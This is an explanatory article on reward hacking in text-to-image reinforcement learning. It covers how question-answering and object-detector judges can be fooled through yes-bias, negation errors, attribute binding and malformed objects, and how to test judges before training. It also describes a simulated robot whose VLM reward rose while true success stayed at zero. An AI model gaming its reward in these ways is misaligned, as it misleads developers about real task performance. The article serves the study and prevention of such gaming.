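# How image generators game question-answering and object-detector rewards

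## How the rewards score an image

A text-to-image generator is a model that makes an image from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned pictures. After this training, its images usually look good but match their prompts only loosely. A prompt for four giraffes may produce three, and a prompt for a red bench and a blue ball may produce a blue bench. Such failures are common with compositional prompts, which specify several objects with their counts, attributes or positions. Many developers therefore add another training stage, in which the generator makes images and an automatic judge gives each one a score, called the reward, for how well it matches its prompt. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce images like those that scored high.

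*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the extra stage to raise the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a publicly available generator from Stability AI, from 63% to 95% on a standard test of object counts, colours and positions. But a judge stands in for a person looking at the picture, and a generator can raise its score in ways that no person would call an improvement. It can add extra copies of an object, write a word where the object should be, or use the same layout every time.

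A question-answering reward scores an image using a vision-language model's answers to questions about whether the image shows what the prompt asks for. A detector reward uses fixed rules to compute a score from the boxes, labels and confidences that an object detector returns. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) also lists rewards that predict which image people would prefer, but those measure general appeal more than agreement with the prompt.

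### Training on scored images

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Normally, the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step, which makes the generator's attempts more varied and gives each step a probability that training can raise or lower. For each training prompt, the generator makes a group of 24 images, using 10 steps per image instead of the usual 40. The judge scores the finished images. Training then raises the probability of steps that led to images scoring above the group's average and lowers it for steps that led to images scoring below. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

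The generator learns only from differences in score among its own attempts and is never shown a correct picture of four giraffes. This training method can also be used with other types of generator. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece much as a language model builds a sentence, for about 3,000 steps using scores from several judges.

### What counts as reward hacking

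Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. They distinguish a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which is what training optimises. Reward hacking is the case in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal test concerns pairs of policies, where a policy is any settled way of acting (here, the generator as it stands at some moment in training). Write J for a policy's average score. The two rewards are hackable if there exist policies π and π′ such that

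J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words: some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Their intuition is that a proxy can safely leave things out as long as the omissions together matter no more than any single thing it keeps. Image rewards fall well short of this standard. A rule that checks for four giraffes, a red bench and their positions leaves out anatomy, lighting, realism and everything else, which together matter much more than whether the bench is red.

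In general, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. A generator is a stochastic policy, since one prompt can yield many images, so practically every judge is hackable in this strict sense, and the label doesn't help in choosing between judges. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation. A practitioner therefore needs to know whether a given training run has reached a point where the two rewards disagree.

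*Correlated Proxies* (2024) judges reward hacking against a base policy. In its traffic example, a driving policy counts as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of typical human driving. For images, the obvious base is the generator before the extra training, so the generator has hacked the reward if the judge's score has risen but the images are worse than the starting version's. Work on image generators often uses the term more broadly. Hong and colleagues include cases where the reward rises but the images don't improve, even if they get no worse. That broader sense matters to someone deciding whether to believe a benchmark gain, so reward hacking here means raising the judge's score without improving what it was meant to measure.

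The rewards are meant to measure a goal that has no formula, but its three parts are fairly clear. First, the image should show what the prompt asks for, as an ordinary viewer would read it. This includes correct binding, which means tying each attribute and relation to the right object. A prompt for a red cube and a blue ball, for example, should not produce a blue cube and a red ball. Second, the image should be coherent, so a giraffe should have four legs. Third, repeated requests should not all produce the same image. Liu and colleagues treat a rise in reward as hacking when image quality or diversity declines along with it. Diversity is especially hard to measure because it is a property of a set of images, and the judges described below score one image at a time.

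### Question-answering rewards

One way to score an image against a prompt, such as "four giraffes left of a red bench", is to turn the prompt into a few questions about the image. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text and returns text, then answers them.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, do this with a language model, GPT-3, that splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions for each. For the giraffe prompt the elements would be roughly "four", "giraffes", "left of", "red" and "bench". The right answer to one question of each pair is "yes" ("Are there four giraffes?"), and the right answer to the other is the element itself ("How many giraffes are there?", with a list of numbers to choose from). A second language model then tries to answer every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards the questions on which the two models disagree. The vision-language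 model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of correct answers:

score = (number of answers that match the expected answer) / (number of questions).

Suppose all ten questions survive and the image shows three giraffes instead of four, correctly placed beside a red bench. The two questions about number are answered wrong, so the image scores 0.8. An image with four giraffes on the wrong side of the bench also scores 0.8. Every question has equal weight, so how much a mistake lowers the score depends on how many questions the language model wrote about that part of the prompt. The answer choices can also omit the correct answer. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asks for three dogs and the choices for "how many dogs are there?" run from 1 to 4, so none is correct for a picture of six.

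Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, tightened the procedure. They wanted each question to ask about one fact only, since a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean no motorcycle or a motorcycle of another colour. They also wanted no duplicates, which inflate the weight of one part of the prompt, and no absurd sequences, having found models that deny there is a motorcycle and then affirm that it is blue. So their method breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves and records which depend on which. The giraffe prompt gives five:

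- there are giraffes;
- there is a bench;
- the giraffes number four (depends on the giraffes);
- the bench is red (depends on the bench);
- the giraffes are left of the bench (depends on both).

If the answer about the bench is "no", the method skips the questions about its colour and position. The score is again an average over the answers, so anyone who turns this into a reward has to decide how to count skipped questions. An image with four giraffes and no bench scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4, if skipped questions count as failures, and 2 out of 3, or 0.67, if they are left out of the average. An image with four giraffes and a bench that is the wrong colour and on the wrong side scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6, because all five questions apply. Leaving skipped questions out therefore gives the image with no bench a higher score than the one with a badly drawn bench.

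VQAScore, introduced by Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, puts the whole prompt into a single yes-or-no question, such as does this figure show "four giraffes left of a red bench"? The score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to "Yes" as its answer, and the model does not need to generate any text. Lin and colleagues argue that splitting a prompt can lose the information about which description belongs to which person or object. From "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", the Davidsonian method produced the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", neither of which settles who is angry. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this problem. However, unlike a list of answers, a single score of 0.4 does not show which part of the prompt the image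 failed to match.

VQAScore uses the plain probability of "Yes". Other rewards normalise it, dividing by the combined probability of the two permitted answers:

normalised score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

Hong and colleagues use the same formula, but with the probability of "no" in the numerator, for a reward that checks whether an image contains unrealistic flaws. Plain and normalised scores can differ widely. If a model puts 3% on "yes", 1% on "no" and the rest on other words, the plain score is 0.03 and the normalised score is 0.75. *DEPICT* (2026), a metric that combines several scores, still uses the plain version for its overall term, taking the probability of "Yes" in response to VQAScore's question.

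Probabilities make the reward more fine-grained. Two images that would both earn a "yes" can score 0.93 and 0.91, and training can act on that difference even if it is meaningless.

All these designs share a weakness, which is that the right answer is nearly always "yes". VQAScore rewards only that answer, and it is the right answer to all five Davidsonian questions for the giraffe prompt. A model with a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, will therefore give poor images high scores. TIFA's second type of question offers some protection because a question like "how many?" can't be answered with "yes".

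### Detector rewards

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "giraffe", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A detector reward applies rules to that list.

The best-known set of rules is GenEval, a test that Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt published in 2023 and that developers now also use for training. Its pipeline finds the boxes, identifies each object's colour, and infers spatial relations from the boxes' positions. Its tasks cover single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, positions and matching colours to objects. Its prompts, such as "a photo of four giraffes" or "a photo of a bench left of a bear", are simpler than the giraffe example. Grounding DINO, another common basis for rewards, is an open-set detector. It takes the names of the objects to look for as text, so a reward built on it can cover objects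 outside a fixed list of labels.

Before any rule can apply, someone has to decide which boxes to believe. The usual device is a confidence threshold, below which a box does not count. Suppose the image shows four giraffes, one of them half hidden, left of a red bench, and the detector returns these boxes (the numbers are invented):

| Label | What is really there | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| giraffe | giraffe | 0.96 |
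| giraffe | giraffe | 0.93 |
| giraffe | giraffe | 0.88 |
| giraffe | half-hidden giraffe | 0.46 |
| giraffe | patterned tree trunk | 0.34 |
| bench | bench | 0.91 |

In the same image, a detector counts five giraffes at a confidence threshold of 0.3, four at 0.4 and three at 0.5. The tree trunk counted as a giraffe is a false positive, a detection of something that isn't in the image. A lower threshold admits more false positives, while a higher one misses more real objects that are small or partly covered. A generator in training can also change the count by drawing things that raise a box's score above the threshold.

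Liu and colleagues turn the number of boxes into a reward with the formula

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref,

where N_gen is the number of objects detected and N_ref the number the prompt asks for. With four giraffes requested, four detected gives 1, three or five gives 0.75, and eight gives 0. As written the formula has no floor, so nine giraffes would give −0.25. Near misses earn most of the reward, which helps early in training, when perfect counts are rare and an all-or-nothing score would leave few differences to learn from.

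Prompts that specify colour or position are scored in two stages. An image earns part of the reward if the count is right, and the rest if the colour or position is also right. Liu and colleagues do not say how large the first part is. For "left of", the natural rule compares the horizontal positions of two boxes. If the prompt asks for four giraffes left of a bench, the designer must also decide whether all four have to be left of it or whether one is enough. The main attraction of a detector reward is that every such decision can be inspected. Both Hu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues object that detectors handle objects, counts, colours and positions but miss most other things a prompt might mention, such as activities, materials or style.

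These rewards also don't measure most of what makes a picture good. The detector reduces an image to a list of boxes, labels and colours, and two images with the same list get the same reward, however different they look. Hong and colleagues show two images for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", one clean and one visibly distorted, and their Grounding DINO reward gives both 0.9. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the general phenomenon compression. An evaluator maps many different outputs to one score, so training does not favour any of them over the others.

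Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on the GenEval reward in two runs, one with a KL penalty (a training term that grows as the generator departs from its starting version) and one without. Both runs finished with a reward of 0.95, so the reward alone gave no reason to prefer either. On DeQA, an automatic measure of visual quality, the starting generator scored 4.07, the run with the penalty ended at 4.01, and the run without it ended at 2.77.

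### From scores to training pressure

GRPO does not use the reward directly. It converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how an image did relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the steps that produced the image more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the more the probabilities change.

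| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.043 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The last image of the second group might be a complete failure, an empty field. The last image of the first group might be perfectly good, with slightly softer outlines that cost it a tenth of a point. Training pushes against both equally hard. (The figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives 0.5 and −1.5, again the same in both rows.)

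Subtracting the mean removes any constant that all the rewards share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. In a group with just two distinct scores, the size of the gap between them therefore has no effect. This means that the unstated split of partial credit for colour and position matters only when a group contains three or more distinct scores. If every image in a group has the right count and some also have the right colour, any split of the reward gives the same advantages.

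The effect is stronger in larger groups. If one image out of 24 scores slightly higher than the other 23, which all tie, its advantage is the square root of 23, about 4.8, and each of the others gets about −0.21. An image that scores just a hundredth of a point higher because of a quirk in the scoring model can therefore be reinforced very strongly. Liu and colleagues also assign the same advantage to every step of generating an image. The advantage doesn't distinguish the part of the picture that earned the score from the rest, so if the image with the right number of giraffes also has a bench that melts into the grass, the melting bench becomes more probable too.

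Normalisation lets one method work with rewards on any scale. It also lets Liu and colleagues train on crude ten-step images, because an image need only be better than others in its group to be informative. But it is likely to cause trouble later in training. At the start, the images in a group differ in important ways, with some showing four giraffes and others two. Once nearly all of them show four, the remaining differences in score come increasingly from whatever else affects the judge, and normalisation scales those differences up to the size of the earlier ones. Skalse and colleagues describe a matching pattern from earlier experiments with other kinds of agent, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then collapses, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising.

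### What gaming requires

Small gaps in score do no lasting damage if they are random. If a reward model scores soft outlines higher on one prompt and sharp ones higher on the next, the resulting updates to the generator largely cancel over thousands of groups. The generator can learn to game the reward only if the errors are systematic, with higher scores going repeatedly to images that share a feature not specified in the prompt. Yes-bias is such an error when particular kinds of image trigger it, and so is a detector's tendency to label patterned tree trunks as giraffes.

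The generator must also be able to produce images that trigger the judge's error, because GRPO can only reinforce images that appear in a sampled group. If a judge accepts the written word "giraffe" in place of the animal, a generator must be able to spell to exploit it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is at risk because it already rendered requested text with 59% accuracy before the extra training. Adding noise during sampling makes the images more varied, and Liu and colleagues found that reward rose slowly with too little noise and faster with a moderate amount. The added variety can produce a first correct picture of four giraffes, but it can also produce a first picture that exploits the judge.

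Training must also select for the feature, so images with it must outscore images without it in the same group. If all 24 images contain a false giraffe, or none do, the feature doesn't affect any image's advantage. If the false giraffe raises the count score but lowers the position score by the same amount, the total score doesn't change. A KL penalty can also prevent selection if the feature moves the generator so far from its starting version that the penalty outweighs the gain in score.

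## Testing the judge before training

The judge usually stays fixed while the generator trains, so the errors that a generator could exploit are there from the start. A team can look for them before training, when they are easier to fix. To do this, the team needs a few hundred images whose contents people have checked. It runs the judge on them exactly as it will in training, with the same question wording, confidence thresholds and rule for turning answers into a score.

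### Pairs that differ in one fact

The most informative test images come in pairs that differ in one fact. For the prompt "four giraffes left of a red bench", one image matches the prompt and the other shows the same scene with three giraffes. The judge scores both against that prompt. If the scores differ, the missing giraffe is the reason, and if they are equal, the judge failed to detect the change. With two unrelated images, a difference in scores could also come from lighting, layout or other features.

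Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built 10,000 such pairs. A language model proposed objects, and Stable Diffusion generated the images for each pair, one with the object and one without it. The object detector OWL-ViT then checked that the object appeared only in the image meant to contain it. A team that plans to train on a detector reward should have people do that last check, at least on a sample, because a detector that misses half-hidden cups would label pictures containing them as cup-free, and the test would not reveal the error.

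Each type of fact needs its own pairs, because a judge can be good at colours and poor at positions. These examples are invented:

| Type of fact | Prompt | What the second image shows | Question whose right answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | a table and a cup | a table alone | Is there a cup? |
| Count | four giraffes | three giraffes | Are there four giraffes? |
| Colour | a red bench | a green bench | Is the bench red? |
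| Position | giraffes left of a bench | giraffes right of a bench | Are the giraffes left of the bench? |
| Binding | a red cube and a blue ball | a blue cube and a red ball | Is the cube red? |
| Absence | a table without a cup | a table with a cup | Is the table free of cups? |
| Structure | a giraffe | a giraffe with five legs | Does the giraffe have four legs? |

Another useful pair replaces the cup with the written word "cup", since some vision models accept the word for the thing.

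For each type of question, the team then works out two rates:

false-positive rate = ("yes" answers where "no" is right) / (all questions where "no" is right),

true-positive rate = ("yes" answers where "yes" is right) / (all questions where "yes" is right).

If the reward is an average over the judge's answers, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is how much more often an image earns a point when it should than when it shouldn't. If the two rates are equal, the question adds only noise, and if the false-positive rate is higher, images that should fail the question earn the point more often than images that should pass. The same applies to a detector reward, where a false positive is a rule that passes when it should fail.

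Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. Suppose "yes" is right for 90% of the test questions, and the judge answers "yes" 95% of the time when it should and 30% of the time when it shouldn't. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 92.5%, only 2.5 percentage points higher than if it answered "yes" to everything. Hu and colleagues checked five answering models for TIFA against people's answers to 1,029 questions and found accuracies from 76% to 85%. These figures don't show how often the models reported something that was missing from the image.

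The test also has to be large enough. If the judge gives 30 false positives on 100 questions of one type, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 39%. If it makes no mistakes on 100 questions, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Training samples many thousands of images, so an error too rare to appear in the test can still occur during training, and the generator can learn to exploit it.

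### Yes-bias

Yes-bias is easy to overlook because "no" is rarely the right answer to the usual questions. In TIFA's published set, 17,226 of the 25,829 questions are binary. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) examined TIFA, the Davidsonian method and VPEval, which adds an object detector and a text reader. In all three, the right answer is by design "yes" or, for many multiple-choice questions, the first option in the list. Vision-language models tend to give these answers whatever the image shows. Ross and colleagues point out that a few lines of code that print "yes" or the first option could replace the vision-language model and still score high.

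This weakens the protection that TIFA's multiple-choice questions seemed to offer, because a model can pick the first option. Shuffling the options removes that advantage and takes very little effort.

Ross and colleagues also ran two checks that any team can copy. In one, they paired each prompt with a random image from the dataset, and the scores of every metric fell sharply. In the other, they gave the questions to a language model that never saw the image, and it scored only a little below the full metrics. Both results make sense if most answers can be guessed from the question alone, but a vision-language model still answers "no" when the picture is wholly unrelated. A generator in training rarely makes pictures that are so far off, and more often leaves out a single object, such as the cup on a table. Neither check shows much about how the judge handles that kind of error.

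To see how much a false-positive rate matters, suppose a prompt asks for five items and the judge answers one question about each. It answers "yes" 95% of the time when the item is in the image and 30% of the time when it isn't, and its answers are independent.

| Image | Chance of full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| all five items | 0.95⁵ = 77% | 0.95 |
| one item missing | 0.95⁴ × 0.30 = 24% | 0.82 |
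| two items missing | 0.95³ × 0.30² = 8% | 0.69 |

In a group of 24 images that all lack the cup, about six will get full marks. GRPO then reinforces those six over the other eighteen, although they match the prompt no better.

The harm depends on which six they are. If the false positives fall at random, the updates they cause largely cancel out. Faithful images still get full marks about three times as often as images with one item missing, so the generator keeps improving, but more slowly. Even a judge that answers "yes" to everything gives the generator nothing to exploit, because it scores all images in a group the same.

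Now suppose that a quarter of the cupless tables have a vase on them, and that the judge reports a cup in 90% of those images and in 10% of the other cupless images. The overall false-positive rate is again 30% (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10). But a table with a vase gets full marks 73% of the time, while a table with neither a cup nor a vase gets them 8% of the time. Training can act on that difference in group after group, so a generator that seldom draws cups will learn to draw vases. The reward will then do little to correct the mistake, because replacing the vase with a real cup raises the chance of full marks only from 73% to 77%.

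As vases appear in more of the generated images, the false-positive rate rises from 30% towards 90%. The rate measured before training is only a starting value, so a team should also compare the false positives, note what they share, and recalculate the rate separately for images with and without that feature. A judge with a 30% rate that doesn't vary with any visible feature may be safer to train on than one with a 5% rate whose false positives all contain vases.

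### Negation

The prompt "a table without a cup" asks for something to be missing, which none of the common judges handles naturally.

Suppose a prompt asks for a scene with no cup, but TIFA's language model lists "cup" as an element and writes "is there a cup?" with "yes" as the expected answer. An image with a cup then gets full marks, and an image without one loses a point. TIFA's filter may catch the mistake, but it discards the question, so the judge no longer checks for the cup. The Davidsonian method can state the requirement correctly as "there is no cup", but the vision-language model still has to process the negation correctly.

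VQAScore also depends on the model understanding negation. If the model is asked whether the figure shows "a table without a cup" and ignores "without", it will give a higher score to a table with a cup, and training on that score would make the generator add cups.

A detector can check for absence without any language, because a rule can require that no box carry the label "cup". The designer has to write that rule separately because the counting formula that Liu and colleagues use divides by the number of objects the prompt asks for, which here is zero. The rule also rewards the generator when the detector misses a cup, so the generator can pass either by leaving out the cup or by drawing one so small or well hidden that the detector's confidence falls below the threshold.

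Most tests of negation cover CLIP and similar models, which turn an image and a text into lists of numbers and compare them. Several rewards that predict human preference build on CLIP. In NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples, Alhamoud and colleagues gave such models an image and four captions that differed only in what they affirmed or denied. Most of the models scored at or just above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption affirmed something, but only 3% of the time when it denied something.

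That 3% is far below chance, so CLIP's errors on the denials were systematic. Ignoring the word "not" would produce this pattern, because "this image does not include a dog" then matches pictures of dogs best. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP represents "a dog" and "no dog" almost identically. Larger versions, with up to 632 million parameters instead of 86 million, did no better. One model trained specifically on negation had a different fault, giving all negated captions nearly the same representation, whichever object they denied. Further training on millions of negated captions raised CLIP's score on everyday photographs from 39% to only 54%.

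Question-answering rewards instead use models that generate text. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these models on 7,379 two-choice questions. GPT-4o inserted a negation into existing questions, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" and the right and wrong answers swapped. Accuracy fell by 29.7 percentage points on average. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their mistakes were on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

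Because negating a question swaps its right and wrong answers, a model that ignored every "not" would get only about 8% of the negated questions right. Qwen2-VL would score 72.7% if it ignored the negation in about 23% of the questions and otherwise did as well as before. That error rate would be a serious problem in a reward. But these questions cover charts, documents and school science as well as everyday scenes, and few resemble "is the table free of cups?", so the rate for a particular judge could be much lower or higher.

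A larger judge isn't always safer either. In some model families, Zhang and colleagues saw hints that accuracy on negated questions falls as models get larger, then recovers. They suggest that a medium-sized model has become better at answering the question without the "not" but hasn't yet learned to take the "not" into account. They also note that the word is rare in training data, appearing in only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA, a widely used open model.

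Work from 2026 reports progress on negation but no solution. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes negation as unresolved even after training on negated captions. *HANCLIP* (2026) tested a new training method on NegBench's retrieval task, in which a model must find the image that matches a caption containing a negation. With the strongest model, the right image came first 46.3% of the time, up from 43.8%. Both papers are more relevant to CLIP-based rewards than to question-answering judges, and Qwen2-VL has since had a successor, so a team has to measure the judge it intends to use.

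A simple way to avoid the problem in a question-answering reward is to ask "is there a cup?" and give the point for "no". In the invented example, the judge would then give the point to 70% of tables without a cup and 5% of tables with one. That difference of 65 percentage points is the same as for an ordinary question, and the judge doesn't have to interpret a negation.

### Binding

For the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", a judge that checks only for the right words or the right objects and colors will accept an image of a blue cube and a red ball.

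Two tests from 2022 made this problem well known. Each example in Winoground, by Thrush and colleagues, has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. ARO, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, showed that CLIP-type models often treat a caption as a bag of words, registering the words but largely ignoring their order.

A team can adapt Winoground's design to test a reward. Let P₁ be the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" and P₂ the prompt with the colours exchanged, and let I₁ and I₂ be images that match them. With s for the judge's score, the judge passes if

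s(P₁, I₁) > s(P₁, I₂) and s(P₂, I₂) > s(P₂, I₁).

Each half of the test compares two images for the same prompt, as GRPO does. A judge must get both halves right to pass, because one half alone can mislead. A pure bag-of-words judge gives P₁ and P₂ the same score for any given image. If it scores I₁ higher, it does so for both prompts and gets only the first comparison right. Over many pairs, it would get half of the single comparisons right, the same as guessing, but it would never pass the full test. A judge that guessed would pass a quarter of the time. A result near zero is therefore a sign that the judge ignores word order, while a result near 25% suggests that it responds to something unrelated.

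Ross and colleagues tested for bag-of-words behaviour by scrambling the words within each question. Scores fell for all three question-answering metrics. They fell least for CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure the similarity between prompt and image. Question-answering judges therefore make some use of word order. But a scrambled question such as "image animals are what in the the?" is hard to answer for reasons unrelated to binding, so the drop doesn't show that the judges can tell a red cube from a blue one.

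Ross and colleagues also scored Winoground's captions with the real images that belong to them. The Davidsonian metric gave these images an average of 64%, compared with 79% for ordinary photographs and captions. Since the images match their captions, much of the shortfall must come from the questions or the answers. One generator's images for the same captions scored higher than the real ones, at 68%. They suggest that real images are busier and harder to read. If so, a generator could raise its score by simplifying the scene, without improving binding.

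More recent judges can disagree completely about a spatial relation, which is another form of binding. In one example from Hong and colleagues, Grounding DINO gave two images for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors" the highest score, 1.0. ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, gave both 0. At least one judge must be badly wrong about the position or one of the objects. A single prompt can't show how common such disagreements are, but comparing two judges on the same images is a quick way to find cases for a person to check.

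The mistakes to look for depend on the judge's design. The question "is the cube red?" ties the colour to the object, but "is there something red?" would also accept a picture of a blue cube and a red ball. VQAScore relies entirely on its model to match colours to objects. GenEval's rules tie each colour to a box, which should work well when objects stand apart, but if a blue ball sits in front of a red cube, the cube's box contains a lot of blue. An open-set detector given the text "red cube" might return a box for any cube or for anything red, so the test should include images that contain a blue cube and a red ball but no red cube.

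A judge that does well on one type of fact may do badly on another. When Alhamoud and colleagues added negations to the captions for their synthetic image pairs, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be sensitive to word order, became 23.0% less successful at finding the right image. This was the largest drop among the models they tested.

### Malformed objects

Hong and colleagues tested whether judges notice malformed objects. They collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean and one visibly malformed image for the same prompt, and recorded which image each judge scored higher.

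| Judge | What it measures | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | match with prompt | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | match with prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | match and quality | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 |
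| MANIQA | image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |

Hong and colleagues summarise each row as an accuracy, counting a tie as half a success. Grounding DINO (0.58) and HPS (0.53) have similar accuracies for different reasons. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, and ORM did so in 74%, so the defects usually did not affect their scores. HPS never gave a tie, but it scored the malformed image higher almost as often as the clean one.

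If a judge chose at random in each of the 202 pairs, it would pick the clean image between about 87 and 115 times in 95% of such tests. HPS and DeQA fall within that range, so their results don't show a preference either way. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA fall below it, so their preference for the malformed images is probably real.

If a judge gives malformed and well-formed images the same score, training neither encourages nor discourages the defect. The defect can still spread, like the melting bench, if the images that contain it score well for some other reason. If the judge scores malformed images higher, training encourages the defect directly, even when everything else in the group is equal. Adding a second judge that penalises defects could be enough in the first case, but in the second its penalty first has to outweigh the extra score from the original judge.

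When a judge of visual appeal prefers malformed images, it may be responding to colour, composition or detail rather than the defects, since images made from the same prompt can differ in these ways too. The cause matters little for training a generator as long as the preferred feature and the defects occur together, but it matters a lot to a team that wants to repair the judge. The team can test for it by editing a clean image so that only the defect changes, for example by adding a fifth leg to a giraffe.

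In the training runs by Liu and colleagues, the run with a KL penalty kept its DeQA score close to the starting value. If DeQA is no better than chance at telling clean objects from malformed ones, that score is weak evidence that the objects stayed intact. The score fell steeply in the run without the penalty, and so large a drop must still reflect some loss of quality.

A judge that tends to favour clean images can still be unsafe to train on. Grounding DINO scored the two images differently in 59 pairs and favoured the clean one in 46 of them, but Hong and colleagues still found malformed objects in images from generators they had trained on it. A judge that usually gives both images the same score does little to stop a defect that comes with a higher score for something else.

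The same data show the risk of using a single question-answering judge. Grounding DINO couldn't tell the two pictures of a handbag and a toaster apart, and ORM scored the distorted one higher, at 1.0 versus 0.60 for the clean one. In a group of images like these, GRPO would reinforce the distorted handbag.

### A robot trained on false positives

The damage done by false positives is hard to measure directly with images, because the true reward is rarely known, but much easier to measure in a robot simulator. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B processed frames from a video of the arm and output 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 if it didn't. These outputs were the only reward. The simulator also recorded whether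 the nut was really on the peg, but training did not use that record.

Across five runs, the judge's reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The false positives often came from reporting success too early, such as while the arm was still picking up the nut. Picking up the nut is much easier than placing it on the peg, so the error was tied to something visible that the robot could easily produce, like the vase in the invented example.

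Gumbsch and colleagues also measured the judge's two rates on clips from three successful demonstrations of each task. They then had a vision-language model rewrite the judge's instructions up to 100 times per attempt, and kept each change that improved the judge's answers on the demonstrations. In scoring those answers, they weighted avoiding false positives 100 times as heavily as recognising successes.

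| Task | True positives before | False positives before | True positives after | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |
| fit a square nut | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| pick up and place a can | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |

A false-positive rate means little without the true-positive rate. In the first row, the false-positive rate was only 5.3%, but the judge reported success about nine times as often in clips of unfinished attempts as in clips of finished ones. In the second row, the false-positive rate was 0% because the judge never reported success. For the can, the false-positive rate was much higher, at 26.1%, but the judge recognised every success, so its answers were still very informative.

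With the rewritten instructions, success rates were up to 40% higher in the simulated tasks and, after 100 attempts, about 20% higher on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same few demonstrations they had used to choose the instructions. Some of the new instructions also misdescribe the scene. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model sees it as red. A team that adjusts an image judge in this way should set aside some test pairs and measure the final rates on those.

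The robot experiment differs from image-generator training in several ways. The robot's judge gave a verdict at every step, which creates many opportunities for a false positive. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this setup to make the effect easy to see. In their main experiments, the judge gave one verdict at the end of each attempt, much as an image judge scores only the finished picture. With the original instructions, robots in that setup succeeded at some tasks, though far less often than robots trained on the true reward. The training method also differed from GRPO. The study is therefore no basis for predicting how far an image generator's true performance would fall, but it shows that a current vision-language judge can make false positives systematic enough for training to exploit.

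The drawback of a stricter judge is also different for images. The robot's reward depended on a single question, so the robot could learn even though the judge recognised only 68.8% of successes. If an image reward depended on five independent questions, each with that true-positive rate, a perfectly faithful image would get full marks only 15% of the time. Averaging the answers would suit such a judge better than an all-or-nothing reward.

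## Extra and duplicated objects

A prompt for four giraffes means exactly four, but many rewards check only that there are at least four. These rewards don't penalize extra copies, which can raise the score by giving the detector more chances to find an object. Even a reward that requires an exact number can favour extra copies if the detector often misses objects.

### Rules for counting

For the prompt "four giraffes", a designer could require at least one giraffe, at least four, or exactly four. An exact rule can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit for near misses, as the formula from Liu and colleagues does.

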